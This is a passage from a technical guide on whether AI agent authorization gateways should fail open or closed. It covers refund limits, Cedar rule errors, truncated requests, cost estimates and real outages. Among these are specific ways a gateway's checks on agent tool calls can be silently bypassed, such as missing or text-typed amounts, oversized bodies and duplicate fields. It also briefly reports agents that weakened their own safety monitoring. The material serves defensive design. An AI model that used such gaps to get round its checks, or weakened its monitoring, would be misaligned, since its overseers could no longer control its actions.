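If a call doesn't include an amount, agentgateway treats both expressions as false, so the deny rule doesn't block the call and the allow rule doesn't permit it. If the call goes through, a refund tool might treat the missing amount as a request to refund the whole order, which would be 450 dollars for order 12345.

A field can go missing without an attack, for example if a developer renames "amount" to "refund_amount" or the gateway discards data it can't interpret. Docker's documentation includes a similar limit, for expense claims of up to 500, and Docker leaves out tool arguments that are malformed or in an unsupported form. If the arguments are missing, a "permit" rule that depends on them doesn't match, so Docker refuses the call by default. A "forbid" rule doesn't match either, so it doesn't block the call.

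If a rule is in the wrong part of the configuration, the field it checks can be missing on every call. agentgateway's *MCP authorization* warns that the gateway's separate rules for MCP can't read a tool's arguments. A deny rule on the refund amount would probably never fire there, and an allow rule would never match. The shop has to put the limit in the route's policy, where the arguments are available.

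#### How other products treat the same error

Docker's gateway uses Cedar, which skips any rule that produces an error. Other products handle errors differently, so a rule that is safe in one product can be unsafe in another.

| Product | Deny rule with the amount missing | Allow rule with the amount missing |
|---|---|---|
| agentgateway | Doesn't fire | Doesn't match |
| Docker | Doesn't fire | Doesn't match |
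| SecureAuth | Refuses the call | Doesn't match |
| Strands Agents | Refuses the call | Refuses the call |

SecureAuth applies a deny rule even if its condition produces an error. This closes the gap, but the rule needs to be limited to the right tools. If the shop applied "deny if the amount exceeds 100" to every tool, SecureAuth would also refuse order lookups, because they have no amount. SecureAuth's rule editor helps by showing how many of the selected tools have each field. A "require" rule in agentgateway needs the same care if lookups and refunds share a route.

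Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also uses Cedar but refuses the call whenever Cedar reports an error. Before Cedar evaluates a call, the developer's own code may look up the user's identity or add details such as a role. If that code fails, the toolkit can pass the error to the calling program, refuse the call or let it proceed. By default, it passes on the error, which the calling program then has to handle.

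#### Fallback values

Developers often prevent evaluation errors by supplying a value for a missing field, but that value can cause a policy to allow an action it should refuse. One sample policy from Strands Agents permits software deployments unless the environment is "production". If nobody has specified an environment, the sample code fills in "unknown", so the policy permits the deployment even if the agent is running in production. A rule that permitted deployments only in "staging" would refuse the deployment.

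The shop would make the same mistake if it replaced a missing amount with 0, because 0 is below the limit. agentgateway's *Variables and functions* lists a function for supplying such defaults and describes a change in how missing values are treated. Up to version 0.11, a test for whether the user's token contained an identity always returned true, even if there was no token. The test now returns false without a token, so a rule that relied on it behaves differently after an upgrade.

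A fallback value should always lead to a refusal. A deny rule is safe only if missing data makes its condition true. SecureAuth's test for whether a request comes from a given network returns false when the address is unknown. A rule that denies requests from outside the office network therefore also blocks requests whose address is unknown.

#### Repairing the refund limit

Rewriting the limit as an allow rule is enough only if no other rule allows the refund. If the shop also has a rule that allows the agent to use every tool, agentgateway lets the refund through because it needs only one matching allow rule. In that case, the shop should use a "require" rule.

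Cedar has no "require" rule, but a prohibition can have the same effect. One Cloud Please, a blog on cloud computing, shows a rule that forbids an action unless a field is present and has the right value. For the shop, the rule would be "forbid a refund unless it has an amount and the amount is at most 100". If the amount is missing, the condition is false and the prohibition applies.

This version can still fail if the amount arrives as text, such as "450" in quotation marks. The amount is present, but Cedar can't compare it with a number. The comparison produces an error, so Cedar skips the prohibition, and a broader permission can let the refund through. The gateway should therefore reject arguments of the wrong type before it evaluates the policy.

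The software that calls Cedar can catch the remaining errors. One Cloud Please suggests overriding an "allow" whenever Cedar reports an error, but then a single faulty rule can block every request it applies to. A narrower option is to override the "allow" only when the faulty rule is a prohibition, since skipping a faulty permission can't grant access.

Cedar makes this practical because it identifies each rule that failed. It also checks whether a rule covers the actor, action and resource before evaluating the rule's conditions, and this check can't produce an error. A faulty prohibition written only for refunds would therefore block refunds but not order lookups.

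Like AgentCore, Strands Agents can check rules against the real tools beforehand, and it won't load a policy that misspells a tool's name. In the SecureAuth example, this check would catch "refund_issue" before the rule went live.

### The rule sees only part of the request

A gateway that stored every request in full could run out of memory, so many gateways limit how much they inspect. Guan found that agentgateway used to pass its rules only the beginning of a large request, without marking it as incomplete, and then forward the whole request. A rule that searched for forbidden text could therefore miss any that came later and allow the request.

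Since version 1.4.0, a rule that tries to read the full request fails to evaluate if the request is too large. This is safer for "require" and "allow" rules, which then refuse the request, but it doesn't help "deny" rules, which still let the request through when they fail. An operator who upgraded but kept a deny rule would still have the gap.

agentgateway also offers rules a separate field that holds only the beginning of a large request. This suits a check that needs only the beginning, such as identifying a file's type from its first few bytes. It doesn't suit the refund limit, because the amount could come after a long complaint.

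Other products signal the missing part in different ways. Cloudflare gives rules a shortened copy of a large request and sets a separate field to show that the copy is incomplete. This protects only those rules whose authors remember to test the field. AI Agent Assembly scans certain fields for passwords and other secrets, and replaces any of these fields that exceeds 64 KiB with a marker. This keeps an unscanned secret from leaking, but the tool may then lack data it needs.

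An external decision service may see less of a request than the gateway does. When agentgateway queries one over ordinary HTTP, it sends only the header that carries the user's credentials unless the operator adds others. The operator can also include the request body, up to 8,192 bytes by default, and can turn on an option to send part of a body that is too long. For a limit on refunds, it is safer to leave this option off and set the size limit above the largest request the refund tool accepts. The tool can enforce the same maximum size.

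The gateway and the tool can also read the same request differently. If a call contained two fields named "amount", the gateway might check one while the refund tool used the other. SecureAuth refuses any call with a repeated field name before it evaluates any rules. A gateway could also read the request once, check the values and send the tool a new request built from them.

### Tracing failures in a real system

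The table below traces a failure from the component where it starts to its effect on the action. Each component needs a separate row for each kind of failure, because different settings can control them. DefenseClaw, for example, has different settings for an unreachable gateway and an unreadable reply. The entries should record what the system does, preferably as observed in a test environment, since a field marked "closed" may have no effect.

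The first four rows come from cases in this section. The other rows list common failures, with the results left blank for the reader to fill in. If a failure lets an action through unchecked, someone needs to decide whether that is acceptable for that action.

| Component | Kind of failure | What is returned | What the next layer does with it | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor hook with default settings | Script crashes | Exit code 1 | Cursor treats the hook as failed and continues | Action goes ahead |
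| DefenseClaw gateway with only "hook_fail_mode" closed | Gateway is down | No reply | Hook prints a warning and allows the action | Action goes ahead |
| Deny rule in agentgateway, other refunds allowed | Amount is missing | Error, counted as false | Gateway finds no reason to refuse | Refund goes out |
| Require rule in agentgateway | Amount is missing | Error, counted as false | Gateway refuses the call | Refund blocked |
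| Filter or route that selects the check | Check never starts | | | |
| Decision service | Unreachable or too slow | | | |
| Decision service | Error code or unreadable reply | | | |
| Error handler in the checking code | Catches an unexpected error | | | |
| Code that adds customer data | Value is missing or replaced by a default | | | |
| Refund rule | Amount is text instead of a number | | | |
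| Request inspection | Request exceeds the size limit | | | |

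## Choosing between failing open and failing closed

Once the shop knows which failures let a refund through unchecked, it has to decide which of them it can accept. Some developers make every action fail open or every action fail closed, and there are good arguments for each. The shop can also choose separately for each kind of action. Three rough estimates show why order lookups and refunds need different settings.

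### The case for failing closed

AegisAgent's *ADR-0005* (2026) is a design record for an authorization gateway that checks agents' tool calls. The developers considered letting actions through during an outage and logging them. They rejected this because an attacker who can cause an outage, or waits for one, "gets unchecked execution exactly when they want it most".

An outage also shouldn't widen an agent's permissions. If the shop's gateway fails open, an outage of the decision service removes the refund agent's limit of 100 dollars per payment, a change nobody in finance approved.

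AegisAgent also follows the principle of fail-safe defaults by denying anything it doesn't recognise, such as an unregistered agent or an unknown tool.

The developers accept that a network fault or an unreachable approval store will stop legitimate work, and conclude that reliability matters more for a gateway than for most software. They also warn that each new feature needs its own review, because new code doesn't fail closed automatically. The fail-closed rule covers only actions that change something or carry high risk, so AegisAgent could treat reads less strictly when its gateway is unreachable.

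### The case for failing open

The hooks that send Cursor's prompts and responses to the Prisma AIRS scanner let the text through whenever an error occurs. cdot65 argues that "blocking a developer's workflow due to infrastructure issues is unacceptable."

The argument for failing open depends on having other protections. If the scanner is down for ten minutes, the developer can still review the agent's work, and Cursor's own permission settings still apply. Blocking every prompt during that time would stop a whole team from using the agent just to preserve a second line of defence.

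But the hooks fail open in more cases than this argument covers. An unreachable scanner is an infrastructure problem that ends when the service returns. The hooks also let text through when their configuration file is missing, they can't read their input, or their code crashes. Those faults can last for months, because work continues and nobody has a reason to look for them.

A broken check can do serious damage when it stops everything. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a faulty update to the company's bot-detection software triggered serious problems delivering traffic across its network for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025. The code was written on the assumption that its input would always be valid and had no way to continue when it wasn't, so the failure was not a deliberate decision to fail closed.

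Cloudflare has since reviewed how its critical products fail. A product keeps its last good configuration where possible. Otherwise, engineers have decided case by case whether a reduced service is better than none. They chose to fail open for bot detection, since most website owners would rather have extra bots for an hour than have their sites offline.

Strict controls can also lead people to remove them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that some users of OpenAI's Codex responded to frequent approval requests by switching to a mode with no restrictions. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. A check that locks people out during an outage gives them an even stronger reason to turn it off than frequent approval requests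 do.

### A lockout in Cursor

In July 2026, a Cursor user described such a lockout in *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a bug report on Cursor's forum. The user had a hook that checked shell commands, with "failClosed" turned on. Cursor hit an internal error while trying to start the hook, treated the error as a failed check and blocked the command. One window's log contained 163 of these errors, most in bursts after the user moved an agent's tab into an empty window. At other times the same hook ran normally and finished in about a second.

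The agent could still edit files and call MCP tools during a lockout, so it could change code but not run the tests. Reloading the window fixed the problem immediately, and some bursts ended on their own within minutes.

Cursor's staff agreed that a failure inside Cursor shouldn't count as a refusal by the hook. They fixed the two faults behind the errors but didn't change how Cursor treats such failures, so another one would block the shell again.

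The user kept "failClosed" on throughout, and the log supports that decision. Every type of hook failed during the bursts, including one from another company's plugin. Any hook set to fail open would have let actions through unchecked, with no lockout to alert the user.

### How web browsers handled the same choice

Browser makers argued about this choice for more than a decade. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which remains valid for months or years. If someone steals the site's private key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it early, but browsers then have to find out that it was revoked. They could ask the issuer's server about each certificate through a protocol called OCSP. If the server didn't answer, a browser could reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail).

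ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, explains why browsers generally chose soft-fail. Login pages on hotel Wi-Fi often need certificates but block access to OCSP servers. With hard-fail, an attacker could also have taken down many websites by taking down one OCSP server.

The servers were unreliable even without attacks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that about 15% of checks timed out. If a page needed new checks on five certificates and the timeouts were independent, hard-fail would have blocked part of that page

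1 − 0.85^5 ≈ 56%

of the time. Feisty Duck, a publisher of security guides, traces the problem to slow adoption. OCSP became a standard in 1999, but Internet Explorer didn't turn it on by default until 2006, and Firefox followed in 2008. Issuers saw little traffic for years and spent little on their servers, which then struggled when the traffic arrived.

Soft-fail offered almost no protection in return. ImperialViolet (2012) compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a revoked certificate, and someone who can do that can usually block the OCSP check too.

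The 2014 post describes one case where soft-fail helps. An attacker who emails someone a malicious program usually can't intercept that person's traffic, so can't block a check on the program's signature. The shop can therefore ask whether the person who would gain from an unchecked action can also make the check fail. A customer who hides an instruction in a complaint probably can't shut down a decision service on the shop's own network, but might be able to make a judge model time out by sending a very long message.

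Some people thought browsers had given up on hard-fail too easily. *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, by the security software company GRC, reports that the company had used hard-fail in Firefox without "a single problem" for as long as the option had existed. One company's experience is weak evidence against a 15% timeout rate, though reliability may have varied between issuers. *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* states that Mozilla aims to hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible".

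Browsers eventually solved this by no longer querying the issuer's server during each connection. Chrome began to download a daily list of selected revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a more complete version for Firefox, which stores a compressed list of all known revocations and updates it every 12 hours. These updates take about 300 kB of downloads a day. Chrome's list takes about 600 kB and covers roughly 1% of the four million revocations.

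Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 ms as CRLite replaced OCSP. Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* (August 2025) announced a plan for Firefox 142 to drop OCSP for domain-validated certificates, which prove only that the holder controls a web address.

A stored list can be 12 hours out of date, and an attacker who blocks updates can keep it outdated for longer. But a brief fault at an issuer no longer forces the browser to choose between accepting and rejecting a certificate. A gateway gets the same benefit if it decides locally using its last accepted policy. It then has to fail open or closed only when that policy is missing or too old, or when a rule needs an outside service.

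### A rule for comparing the costs

For each kind of action, the choice depends on three estimates:

- q, the chance that the policy would have refused the action
- L, the average harm when an action that the policy would have refused goes through
- B, the average cost of blocking an action that the policy would have allowed

If the gateway fails open, the expected cost per action is qL. If it fails closed, the expected cost is (1 − q)B. The gateway should therefore fail closed when

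qL > (1 − q)B.

The figures below are illustrative. For an order lookup, L might be the harm from showing the agent an order it shouldn't see. For a refund, B might be the harm from a delayed payment and a call from an annoyed customer.

| Action | q | L | B | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | 0.001 | $50 | $2 | $0.05 | $2.00 | Open |
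| Issue a refund | 0.02 | $400 | $5 | $8.00 | $4.90 | Closed |

The rule can also be written as a threshold for q. Failing closed is better when

q > B / (L + B).

The threshold is 3.8% for order lookups and 1.2% for refunds. For lookups, failing open would still be right if the shop had underestimated q by a factor of up to 38. The refund decision is more sensitive to the estimate of q, because 2% is only 1.6 times the threshold. If the true figure were 1%, failing open would be cheaper.

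The shop can estimate q from the share of refund calls in its records that the policy refused. It should count repeated attempts at the same refund once, or an agent that keeps retrying will inflate the estimate. A new tool has no records, but if the policy refuses none of its first n calls, and those calls are typical and independent, the shop can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n. For a gift-card tool with the same L and B as refunds, the shop would need about 250 calls without a refusal to be that confident that q is below 1.2%. It can collect these calls in log-only mode, but calls that the policy would refuse still go through, so the shop might cap the cards at a small value.

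### Where the rule can mislead

An estimate of q from an ordinary week may be too low for an outage. If attackers caused the outage or noticed it, the policy would refuse more of the calls. If they made one order lookup in 20, q would be at least 5%. At 5%, failing open would cost $2.50 per lookup and failing closed $1.90, so even lookups should fail closed. The agents' own behavior could also change q. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

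The rule also treats harm as money the shop can absorb, but nobody can recall an email that contains another customer's bank details. A blocked refund can usually go out three hours later, while the shop may never recover a wrong one. When the estimates are close, it makes sense to prefer the mistake the shop can correct.

Failing closed isn't always the better choice. Suppose the agent is trying to cancel a fraudulent order before the parcel leaves the warehouse. If the gateway blocks the cancellation, the shop loses the goods.

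B rises as an outage gets longer. A customer may not notice a ten-minute delay, but after three hours may phone the shop or dispute the payment. With the other figures unchanged, failing open becomes cheaper for refunds once B exceeds about $8.16. The shop still shouldn't program the gateway to fail open after a certain number of hours, because an attacker would then know how long to keep the outage going. In a long outage, it would be better to bring in staff or allow small refunds.

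When the estimates are very uncertain, it helps to compare the worst cases as well as the averages. The shop normally issues about 24,300 refunds in three hours.

| Three-hour outage | Expected cost | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds fail open | $194,000 | $9.7 million, if the policy would have refused every refund |
| Refunds fail closed | $119,000 | $122,000, if the policy would have allowed every refund |

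The expected costs are fairly close, and a modest error in q could change which is lower, but the worst cases differ by a factor of 80. Failing closed limits the loss to the cost of delaying every refund, as long as B is roughly right. Failing open has no comparable limit, since an attacker could also request more refunds than the shop normally makes.

### Options between open and closed

The simplest compromise is to fail closed for high-risk actions and open for lower-risk ones. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a design in which a separate safety model scores each action an AI system proposes and an enforcement layer decides what to do with the score. If the safety model takes too long, the enforcement layer blocks high-risk actions, such as those that are irreversible or use privileged tools, and sends them for priority review. It may let lower-risk actions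 through, but it must log them and send them for later review.

If the failures continue, a circuit breaker, which is software that temporarily stops calls to a failing service, puts the system into a degraded mode. The shop's gateway could stop querying the decision service after five failures in a row, then try one call every 30 seconds. Otherwise, an agent could wait a second for each of its 40 calls, and the waiting calls would add to the load on the service as it recovered.

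The degraded mode has to be safe, because anyone who can cause a few failures can trigger it. The Prisma AIRS hooks also have a circuit breaker, but once it trips, the hooks let all text through. Malomgré and Simoens's design is safer in principle, because it blocks high-risk actions when the safety model fails. Their main demonstrations cover unsafe and uncertain cases rather than outages, so they provide little evidence of how well the fallback works.

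OpenAI follows a similar principle when its own staff use Codex. Low-risk everyday actions should cause no friction, and higher-risk ones should stop for review. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex also always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled destructive. This only works if the tool's developer added the label, so the shop should keep its own list of tools, mark which ones are dangerous, and refuse any tool that isn't listed.

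For the refund agent, the settings could look like this:

| Action | What the gateway does when it can't complete a check |
|---|---|
| Read an order | Allows it and logs it |
| Refund up to 20 dollars | Allows it until an emergency budget runs out |
| Refund above 20 dollars | Holds it for a later check or human approval |
| Email written by the agent | Holds it |
| Fixed message saying that a request is delayed | Sends it |
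| Anything else | Refuses it |

#### Read-only operation

Because order lookups still work, the agent can find the order, work out the amount and save the refund for later. When the decision service is back, the gateway should check the saved refund as if it were new, because the policy may have changed in the meantime or staff may already have paid the customer.

Read-only operation is a poor fallback if the information the agent can read is sensitive. It would also be of little use for an agent whose main job is to change things, such as one that restarts failed servers.

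#### Human approval

People can make the decision while the automatic check is down, but not as fast. The shop normally issues 135 refunds a minute, so if each took a minute to review, it would need 135 reviewers. Staff could reasonably handle a small group, such as large refunds for customers who have already waited a long time.

Human reviewers also get tired. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions, in which 720 needed approval and an automatic reviewer refused only seven of those. A person who had to find seven bad requests among 720 would soon be tempted to approve everything.

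An approval should apply to one exact action. AegisAgent ties each approval to a digest of the action, gives the approval an expiry time, and marks it as used before the action runs. If an agent got approval for a $90 refund and then changed the amount to $450, the digest would no longer match.

#### Spending limits

Capping each refund reduces L. With a $20 cap, the expected cost of failing open is at most $0.40 per refund, far below the $4.90 cost of failing closed. But the cap doesn't limit the total, so three hours of $20 refunds could still cost $486,000.

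The shop could add a total emergency budget of, say, $5,000. The ten gateway copies would need to share a running total, and the database that holds it might be down as well. It's simpler to give each copy its own $500, tracked on its local disk so that a restart doesn't refill it. But $5,000 covers only 250 refunds of $20, less than two minutes of normal traffic, so the budget would get the shop through a short fault but not a long outage.

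### A change in Google's sample configuration

Vendors' sample configurations matter because many operators will start from them. Google Cloud's samples for Agent Gateway used to fail open. A July 2026 copy of the page set "failOpen" to true in every sample, including those for identity checks and content screening. A June copy of the Chinese version, *使用 Service Extensions 委派授權*, also set it to true. By September, Google Cloud had changed the samples to false, and they were still set that way in November.

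Changing the documentation doesn't change configurations that people have already copied. An operator who used the July sample probably still has a gateway that lets calls through when a check fails. The operator can check by looking for "failOpen" in the running configuration.

The agentgateway project has also moved toward failing closed. After version 1.5, its gateway began to reject streamed content if an external guardrail fails while checking it. Operators who want the old behaviour have to opt in to it.

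Each outside check has its own setting, so the shop could make Google's identity check fail closed and a screen for offensive language fail open. To treat lookups and refunds differently, it would also need to send them to separate checks.

### What a refusal does to an agent

The estimate of B depends on what the agent does after the gateway blocks a call. The agent may find a permitted way to finish, repeat the same request, or stop with the task half done.

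Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that refusals can help an agent succeed. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. If an agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool reports success. With the small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the wrong data behind without an error message.

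Reddy and colleagues added four checks that ran before a tool changed any data. The checks blocked

- cancellations that the policy didn't allow
- baggage changes that broke the allowance
- any change to the number of passengers
- changes to a record that the agent hadn't read

The checks were ordinary code and used no language model. When a check blocked a call, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

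| Test | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 50 tasks, 5 attempts each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repeat with 15 new attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| The 26 tasks in which a check refused a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| The other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| gpt-5.2, 50 tasks, 5 attempts each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The small gain on the other 24 tasks could be chance, which suggests the refusals caused most of the improvement. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks, compared with 8% without the checks. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the test with gpt-5.2, so that result is less certain.

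The checks helped most when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Configurations with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without them did so at most once. The check read the booking directly, so the false information didn't affect the result.

Refusals didn't always help the agent. In another task, it kept triggering the same check and failed all five attempts. On a set of retail tasks where the tools already enforced the rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, though the difference could be due to chance. A bug in one retail check had blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

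The checks also varied widely in quality. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it refused a call, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. Mistaken refusals lower L in the cost rule, because L is an average over everything the policy refuses. If only 2 in 42 of the shop's refused refunds were harmful, L would fall from $400 to about $19. Failing open would then cost about 38 cents per refund and the rule would favour it, but fixing the policy would be better.

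These results come from working checks, so they provide little evidence about refusals during an outage. Reddy and colleagues note that the reason given for a refusal may have helped the agent as much as the block did. A gateway that can't reach its decision service can't give such a reason. If one of Reddy and colleagues' own checks crashes, the call goes ahead, so a crash can't block a valid request. Letting the call through is harmless in a simulation, but a real airline would have to weigh that benefit against the harm from wrong cancellations.

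### Telling the agent why a call failed

Codex uses a separate agent as an automatic reviewer to decide whether it may act outside its sandbox, and it handles the reviewer's refusals and timeouts differently. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the reviewer refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. It may continue only with a much safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. If the reviewer times out, Codex receives a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

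Trębacz and colleagues report that inside OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. In the remaining cases, OpenAI limits further attempts by stopping Codex's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

The agent can respond sensibly only if the error message distinguishes a policy refusal from a fault in the policy check. Suppose the decision service is down and the gateway returns "not permitted" when the agent requests a refund. The agent may wrongly tell the customer that the shop has rejected the claim. It may also look for another way to compensate the customer, such as a gift card. If the gateway instead reports a real refusal as a temporary fault, the agent will keep retrying a refund that the policy forbids.

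CNOE's *Phase 0 Research* (2026) documents this confusion in an open-source system that uses agentgateway. When an agent started, it requested the list of tools on every route at once. The permission database was sometimes slow, and checks timed out after 200 ms. The gateway then failed closed and returned a 403, the same status code it used for a real refusal, so working tools appeared unavailable to the agent's software.

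CNOE's maintainers ruled out failing open. They raised the timeout to ten seconds and decided to sort failures into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Timeout, dropped connection, server error | Try up to three times in total, then report "not ready" |
| Permanent | Unknown address, missing route, invalid configuration | Report at once that it needs attention |
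| Denied | A real refusal by the policy | Report the refusal and never retry |

A 403 could still belong to either the first or the last group. CNOE treats it as a refusal and doesn't retry it unless something else, such as a connection error, points to a timeout. This avoids retrying a forbidden action, but an agent may give up because of a brief fault.

The gateway is a better place to remove the ambiguity because it can detect whether it received a decision. The shop's gateway could return one code for "not permitted", with the policy's reason, and another for "could not be checked", with a time to try again. The second response should also confirm that the gateway didn't forward the refund. Without that confirmation, a new attempt might pay the customer twice.

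### Half-finished tasks

A refusal partway through a task can leave things worse than if the agent had never started. Suppose the agent emails a customer that a refund is on its way and then requests the refund. If the gateway fails closed between those two calls, it blocks the refund after the customer has been told to expect it.

With 900 tasks running and 40 calls in each, about 22 tasks will be between any two consecutive calls when an outage begins. If the agent sends the email before issuing the refund, about 22 customers will receive a false promise. Issuing the refund first would instead leave them with their money but no explanation, which is much easier to put right. The agent should therefore send any message about an action only after the action has succeeded.

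Before the agent changes anything, the gateway could also check with the decision service whether both the refund and the email would be allowed. This would catch a service that is already down or a refund that the policy forbids. The gateway would still have to check each call when the agent makes it, because the service may fail or the policy may change after the first check.

If a check fails partway through, the agent's software should save the task and record which steps are complete. Starting again from the beginning would waste up to 39 calls and could repeat some of the changes. A unique identifier on each refund request prevents the most expensive mistake, which is paying the same refund twice. If the agent resends a request after the outage, the refund system can recognise the identifier and return the earlier result.

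## Releasing a policy change without causing an outage

A policy change can break the checks that enforce it. On 12 June 2025, a faulty entry in a policy database disrupted Google Cloud worldwide for about three hours. The part that failed decides whether each incoming request may go ahead, much as an agent gateway does.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google calls that part Service Control. It checks that each request to a Google API is authorized and within its quota, a limit on how much a customer may use. Each region runs its own copy, which reads policies from a database in that region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, includes Google's full incident report.

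On 29 May, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. The new code ran only if a policy used it, and none did yet, so the gradual release couldn't reveal that the code crashed on missing values. Google also hadn't put the code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, and crashed again each time it restarted and reread them.

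| Time after the change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers started work on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They found the cause |
| About 25 minutes | A switch to turn off the faulty check was ready |
| Within 40 minutes | The switch had reached every region, and smaller regions began to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice, late because the outage had also taken down its status page |
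| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovered in us-central1, one of the largest regions |

The us-central1 region took longest to recover because many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. The copies had no randomized backoff to spread out their attempts. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases.

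Products that depended on Service Control took even longer to recover. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, lists the main incident as ending at 13:49 and the last product as recovering at 18:18.

Google promised to copy policy data to regions in steps, with time between steps to catch problems. It also said it would put changes to critical software behind feature flags, test how its code handles errors, use randomized backoff, and keep its status page running during outages. It planned to split Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so that requests could continue when one check failed.

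Failing open makes sense for quotas. A customer who exceeds a quota for an hour is still authorized to use the service, and the main harm is extra load, whereas failing closed stopped legitimate requests around the world. When a permission check fails open, a stranger may read private data or move money, and adding capacity can't undo that. Google didn't specify in its promise whether authorization checks would also fail open. Separating the modules helps in either case, because a crash in the quota check would no longer take down the permission check.

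The shop should be careful about which rules it treats as quotas. A cap on refunds per hour, for example, should fail closed because it limits how much money the shop can lose.

### Three responses to a malformed policy

A gateway that receives a malformed policy can crash, reject the policy and keep the last one it accepted, or apply the valid parts.

A gateway crash is the worst of these failures because it stops every check, including those the change didn't touch. If the gateway has already saved the bad policy to disk, it will crash again after each restart. The gateway should therefore test a new policy on a few sample calls in a separate process, and replace the old copy only if the test succeeds.

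Claude Code uses both of the other responses. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, it normally applies the valid parts of an update, but if a server update contains nothing valid, it rejects the update and keeps the last accepted settings. When an update is partly valid, Claude Code first removes individual invalid entries, such as a malformed permission rule, and then drops any entire setting that is still invalid. The table shows how this affects a company's rules on tool servers.

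| Fault in the update | What Claude Code does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One entry in the list of banned servers is invalid | Drops the entry | The list no longer bans that server |
| The whole list of banned servers is invalid | Drops the list | The list bans nothing |
| The whole list of allowed servers is invalid | Treats the list as empty | No tool server can be used |
| Nothing in the server's update is valid | Keeps the last accepted settings | Old bans stay, new ones are missing |
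| A settings file on the computer isn't valid JSON | Ignores the file | All the file's rules disappear |

Applying only the valid parts of an update can leave weaker rules than either the old policy or the intended new one. Claude Code replaces its cached policy with the valid parts, so a mistake that invalidates the whole list of banned servers also removes the existing bans. An entirely invalid update would do less harm, because Claude Code would reject it and keep those bans.

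Anthropic drops an invalid ban list because banning every server instead would block servers that the policy never named. For several other settings, it enforces a stricter value until someone fixes the mistake. An invalid organization ID, for example, stops everyone from logging in. An invalid minimum version has no effect, so that a bad update can't prevent Claude Code from starting.

Rejecting the whole update avoids these mixtures, but the old rules can stay in force for a long time without the administrator knowing. Claude Code records the rejection in a debug log on the user's computer, so an administrator who has saved the new rules may assume they apply. A new computer has no earlier settings to keep, so it gets no server rules. When Claude Code drops only part of an update, it warns the developer using the computer rather than the administrator.

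The shop should reject the whole policy, because dropping only a faulty prohibition could leave a broader permission in force. The gateway should report the rejection to the control plane immediately. Under the shop's age limits, a copy that rejects version 42 can't confirm that version 41 is still current, so it stops refunds after about three minutes. That gives the shop little time to publish a corrected version, which is another reason to send each change to one copy first.

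### Empty policies

A format check often won't catch an empty policy, because a file with no rules can be valid. A script that builds the policy from a database might produce an empty policy if its query fails.

An AgentCore policy engine with no policies refuses every call, but a gateway with no policy engine lets agents use any tool available through it, as Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* warns. Deleting the shop's last rule would therefore stop the refund agent, while detaching the engine would remove all the agent's limits.

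AWS tells operators to deploy a new gateway before adding any rules that name it. The shop should attach an enforcing engine before the agent can use the gateway, so that the gateway refuses calls until the shop adds those rules.

If an administrator empties the server's configuration, Claude Code uses the settings on each computer instead, if there are any. But each computer keeps using its cached copy of the old rules until its next successful fetch, and some settings stay in force until the user restarts the program. An administrator who clears the configuration to end an outage may therefore see no change for an hour or more.

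Some empty policies are deliberate, so a gateway can't reject them all. Google's tutorial *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* ends by replacing the agent's policies with empty ones to remove its permissions. The control plane could instead require a second person's approval and an explicit statement that the policy should have no rules. It could require the same approval when a policy suddenly shrinks, for example from 40 rules to three. Blank fields inside a rule need a separate check because they don't change the number of rules.

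### Validating the policy and replaying old calls

The release starts with validation. According to AWS, AgentCore checks that a new policy refers to real tools and analyses it together with the engine's existing policies. By default, AgentCore doesn't create the policy if it finds a problem, but an operator can choose to ignore the findings.

A release script has to wait until the policy's status changes to "ACTIVE" or "CREATE_FAILED", two of the values listed in AWS's *CreatePolicy*. The first reply means only "accepted", so a script that stops there could report success for a policy that AWS then rejects.

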